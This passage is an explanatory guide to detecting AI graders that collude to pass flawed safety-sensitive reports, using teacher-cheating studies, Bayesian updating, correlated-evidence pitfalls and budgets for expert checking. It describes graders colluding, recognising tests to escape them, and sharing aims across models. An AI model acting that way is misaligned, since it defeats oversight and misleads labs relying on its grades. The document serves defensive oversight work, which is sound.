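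They then tested the method in spring 2002, when the school system gave 117 classrooms a closely monitored retest a few weeks after the original exam, according to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*. Jacob and Levitt report in *Catching Cheating Teachers* that scores fell sharply in the classes their method had identified as likely cheaters. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains, as did classes picked at random.

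Those results show that the method distinguished the groups well, but group averages don't give its error rate. The flagged classes' average score could fall sharply even if some of their teachers were innocent. The random classes also couldn't show how many cheats the method had missed, unless there were many. If 5% of teachers cheat, a random group of 20 classes would contain only one cheat on average.

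The design is still useful for testing graders. The classes with large gains but normal answers showed that the retest didn't lower every high score. A lab can copy this by having experts check sensitive reports that passed, reports on other subjects that got equally high grades, and a random sample. If only the sensitive reports that passed are bad, the result isn't explained by the experts being strict.

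Efforts to catch dishonest peer reviewers have been less successful. At many computer science conferences, reviewers bid for the papers they want to review. Members of a collusion ring bid for one another's papers so that they can review them favourably. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) tested existing fraud detection methods on two realistic sets of bids. In one set, members of a ring could get assigned up to 30% of the other members' papers without being detected. The paper concludes that popular tools can't reliably find rings from bids.

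One likely reason is that honest specialists in a small field also bid for one another's papers. The paper suggests using more information, such as how closely each submission matches a reviewer's own work. A lab with AI graders can more simply assign reports at random. Then no grader can choose whose work it grades, and the lab can compare graders fairly because each gets a similar mix of reports.

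### Compare sensitive reports with the rest

A lab can look for the equivalent of a suspicious jump in scores without knowing which reports are sound. In the running example, the two graders passed:

| | Honest grader | Colluding grader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive reports | 24 of 50 (48%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| Other reports | 456 of 950 (48%) | 432 of 950 (45%) |

A gap of about 50 points is far too large to be chance, but a smaller gap would be harder to notice. With only 50 sensitive reports, an honest grader's pass rate on them could easily differ from its usual 48% by up to 14 points. A colluding grader could therefore pass six more flawed reports than an honest one would, and its 60% pass rate could still be due to chance.

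Before it looks at the grades, the lab has to decide which reports count as sensitive. If it tried 20 unrelated definitions, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even with an honest grader.

Even a large gap has an innocent explanation, which is that the sensitive reports may be better. Perhaps the lab gives them to its best author model. The honest grader passes 90% of sound reports, so if all 50 sensitive reports were sound, it would pass 48 or more of them about 11% of the time. The pass rates can't rule this out, so the lab needs outside evidence:

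- **A second grader:** if the sensitive reports really are better, an unrelated grader should also pass more of them. In the example, the honest grader passes 48% of both groups, which counts against this explanation.
- **Experts:** people who read the 50 sensitive reports would find that only 20 are sound, the same 40% as in the rest of the batch.
- **Matched reports:** the lab can plant the same flaw in sensitive and ordinary reports, so that any difference in quality disappears.

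The second grader is the cheapest of these checks to run but also the easiest to doubt, because it could be biased against sensitive reports or share the first grader's aim.

### Update the probability of collusion

To interpret the result of a test for collusion, a lab needs three numbers: how likely collusion was before the test (the prior), how often the test flags colluding graders (the detection rate), and how often it flags honest ones (the false alarm rate).

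Suppose the prior is 5%, the detection rate 80% and the false alarm rate 5%. Out of 2,000 graders like this one, the lab should expect:

| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 175 | 1,825 | 2,000 |

After an alarm, the probability of collusion is 80 / 175, or 46%. After a clean result it is 20 / 1,825, or 1.1%. In general, with prior p, detection rate d and false alarm rate f, the probability after a clean result is

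p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Even though the test is fairly accurate, an alarm is more likely to be false than true, because honest graders are much more common than colluding ones. An alarm is still a good reason to stop relying on the grader for sensitive reports while the lab investigates.

If colluding graders learned to recognise the test and its detection rate fell to 5%, the same as its false alarm rate, a clean result would leave the probability of collusion at the original 5%.

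The lab can estimate the false alarm rate by running the same comparison on harmless subjects, such as databases or compilers, and measuring what share of them raise an alarm. To estimate the detection rate, it can instruct copies of a model to favour sensitive reports and measure what share of the copies the test catches. This estimate will probably be too high, because a grader that colludes on its own initiative may hide its collusion better than one following instructions.

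The prior is the hardest number to justify. The 5% here happens to be close to Jacob and Levitt's minimum for classrooms, but that is no evidence about models. With the same test, different priors give:

| Prior | After a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 46% |
| 20% | 5% | 80% |

Two reasonable people could therefore see the same alarm and disagree about whether the grader is probably colluding. If the lab reports the detection and false alarm rates with the result, each can use their own prior to estimate how likely collusion is.

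### Do not count the same evidence twice

A lab that wants more certainty can run more tests, but it can multiply their error rates only if the errors are independent. Suppose it runs three tests, each with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, and all three results are clean. If the errors were independent, a colluding grader with a 20% chance of escaping each test would escape all three 0.8% of the time, and the probability of collusion would fall from 5% to about 0.05%.

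But suppose the 20% of colluding graders that escape do so because they recognise the format of a test. If all three tests use that format, the same graders escape every time, and the probability of collusion is

(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.95³) = 1.2%

That is about 25 times the figure from multiplying. It is also slightly higher than the 1.1% after a single clean result, because each extra test can falsely flag an honest grader but never catches these colluding graders.

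To combine tests correctly, a lab needs to know how often each new test catches the colluding graders that the earlier tests missed. If a second test catches 80% of all colluding graders but only 10% of those the first missed, a second clean result lowers the probability of collusion only from 1.1% to 1.0%.

The same problem affects alarms. If false alarms happen purely by chance, a second alarm on a fresh set of reports raises the probability of collusion from 46% to 93%. But if they come from honest graders with a lasting bias towards reassuring reports, those graders will set off the alarm again. If colluding graders would too, the probability stays at 46% after the second alarm.

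Bowkis and colleagues describe this problem in safety research more generally. Suppose an AI agent writes ten papers, each giving evidence that the next model isn't scheming. The evidence looks strong if the papers are independent, but if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory could undermine them all. They add that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two are correlated, and that these dependencies can change suddenly. If the next model learns to do something many papers assumed it couldn't, they may all become wrong at once.

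They suggest borrowing methods from safety engineering, such as Bayesian networks, which map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. A lab can start with a simple list of problems that would make several checks wrong together:

| Shared problem | Checks that could fail together |
|---|---|
| The grader recognises tests | Rewording reports, changing the stated author, planting flaws |
| Several models share an aim | Comparing graders, having AI agents repeat studies |
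| Experts share a blind spot | Reading a sample, confirming that planted flaws are real |
| A standard test of deception measures the wrong thing | Expert reading, exact replication, early outcomes |

The lab should count clean results from checks in the same row as little more than one result until it has evidence that the shared problem is absent. Clean results from different rows are stronger evidence. For example, a grader that recognises planted flaws can't use that ability to influence a replication that people carry out.

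### Divide a fixed budget

Extra expert time is usually better spent on a different kind of check than on repeating a quick one. Suppose a lab has run one test with a clean result, leaving a 1.1% probability of collusion. Running the same test ten more times would take ten expert-days and catch none of the colluding graders that recognise its format. A different check that also takes ten expert-days but catches half of those graders would, if clean, lower the probability to about 0.6%.

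Suppose the lab has 100 expert-days for the 1,000 reports in the running example, and an expert can check a report's code, logs and main argument in one day. The models' fees are small by comparison. A reasonable division would be:

| Use | Expert-days |
|---|---|
| Set up the automated checks, including a second grader and matched reports | 10 |
| Check all 50 sensitive reports | 50 |
| Check 20 randomly chosen passes from the other reports | 20 |
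| Keep in reserve to follow up alarms | 20 |

The sensitive reports are only 5% of the batch but get half of the checking time, because honest and colluding graders differ most on them. If the grader is colluding, 63% of the sensitive reports it passes are flawed, compared with about 21% of the other reports it passes. Checking twenty of those other reports would measure their rate to within about 18 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that the two rates differ.

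The lab keeps a reserve because alarms are common. With a 5% prior and the rates above, about one test in 11 raises an alarm, and the chance of collusion after an alarm is 46%. A lab that had used its whole budget on the first round of tests would have to either suspend the grader or keep using it without testing further. If there is no alarm, the lab can use the reserve to repeat the study that matters most to its next decision.

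A lab with only 30 days could check 15 randomly chosen sensitive passes. About nine of the 15 would be flawed with the colluding grader, whereas the honest grader, whose passes are flawed a quarter of the time, would have nine or more flawed passes in only about one in 240 such samples. The smaller sample is enough to catch blatant collusion, but it would probably miss a grader that passes one or two crucial reports dishonestly. If the lab knows which reports could lead it to relax a safeguard, it should check those first and choose the rest at random.

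Checking whether a grade is honest isn't worthwhile if the grade can't affect a decision. For example, if a lab will keep a safeguard whatever the grader concludes about it, it would be more useful to check a grade that could change what the lab does.

### When to repeat the checks

A clean result applies only to the grader, instructions and reports that the lab tested. The lab should repeat the checks whenever it changes the grader or the author model, since error rates can change with either. It should also replace any test whose details may have reached a model's training data.

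A lab should test again when the grades start to matter more. Jacob and Levitt found that cheating by teachers responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, and warned that rules with sharp cut-offs can encourage it. Suppose a lab has used a grader only to decide which reports people read first, and now wants to count its passes towards relaxing a safeguard. A grader that would lie to protect some aim would have had little reason to do so during the earlier tests, so clean results from those tests are weak evidence of how it will behave in the new role.

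Smaller changes also add up. Suppose updates to a grader's instructions, tools and memory create a 0.5% chance each month that it starts to collude. A clean result lowers the probability of collusion to 1.1%, but after eight months it rises back to 5%. A lab that wants to keep it below 3% would have to test again within about four months, with fresh reports and on dates the grader can't predict.
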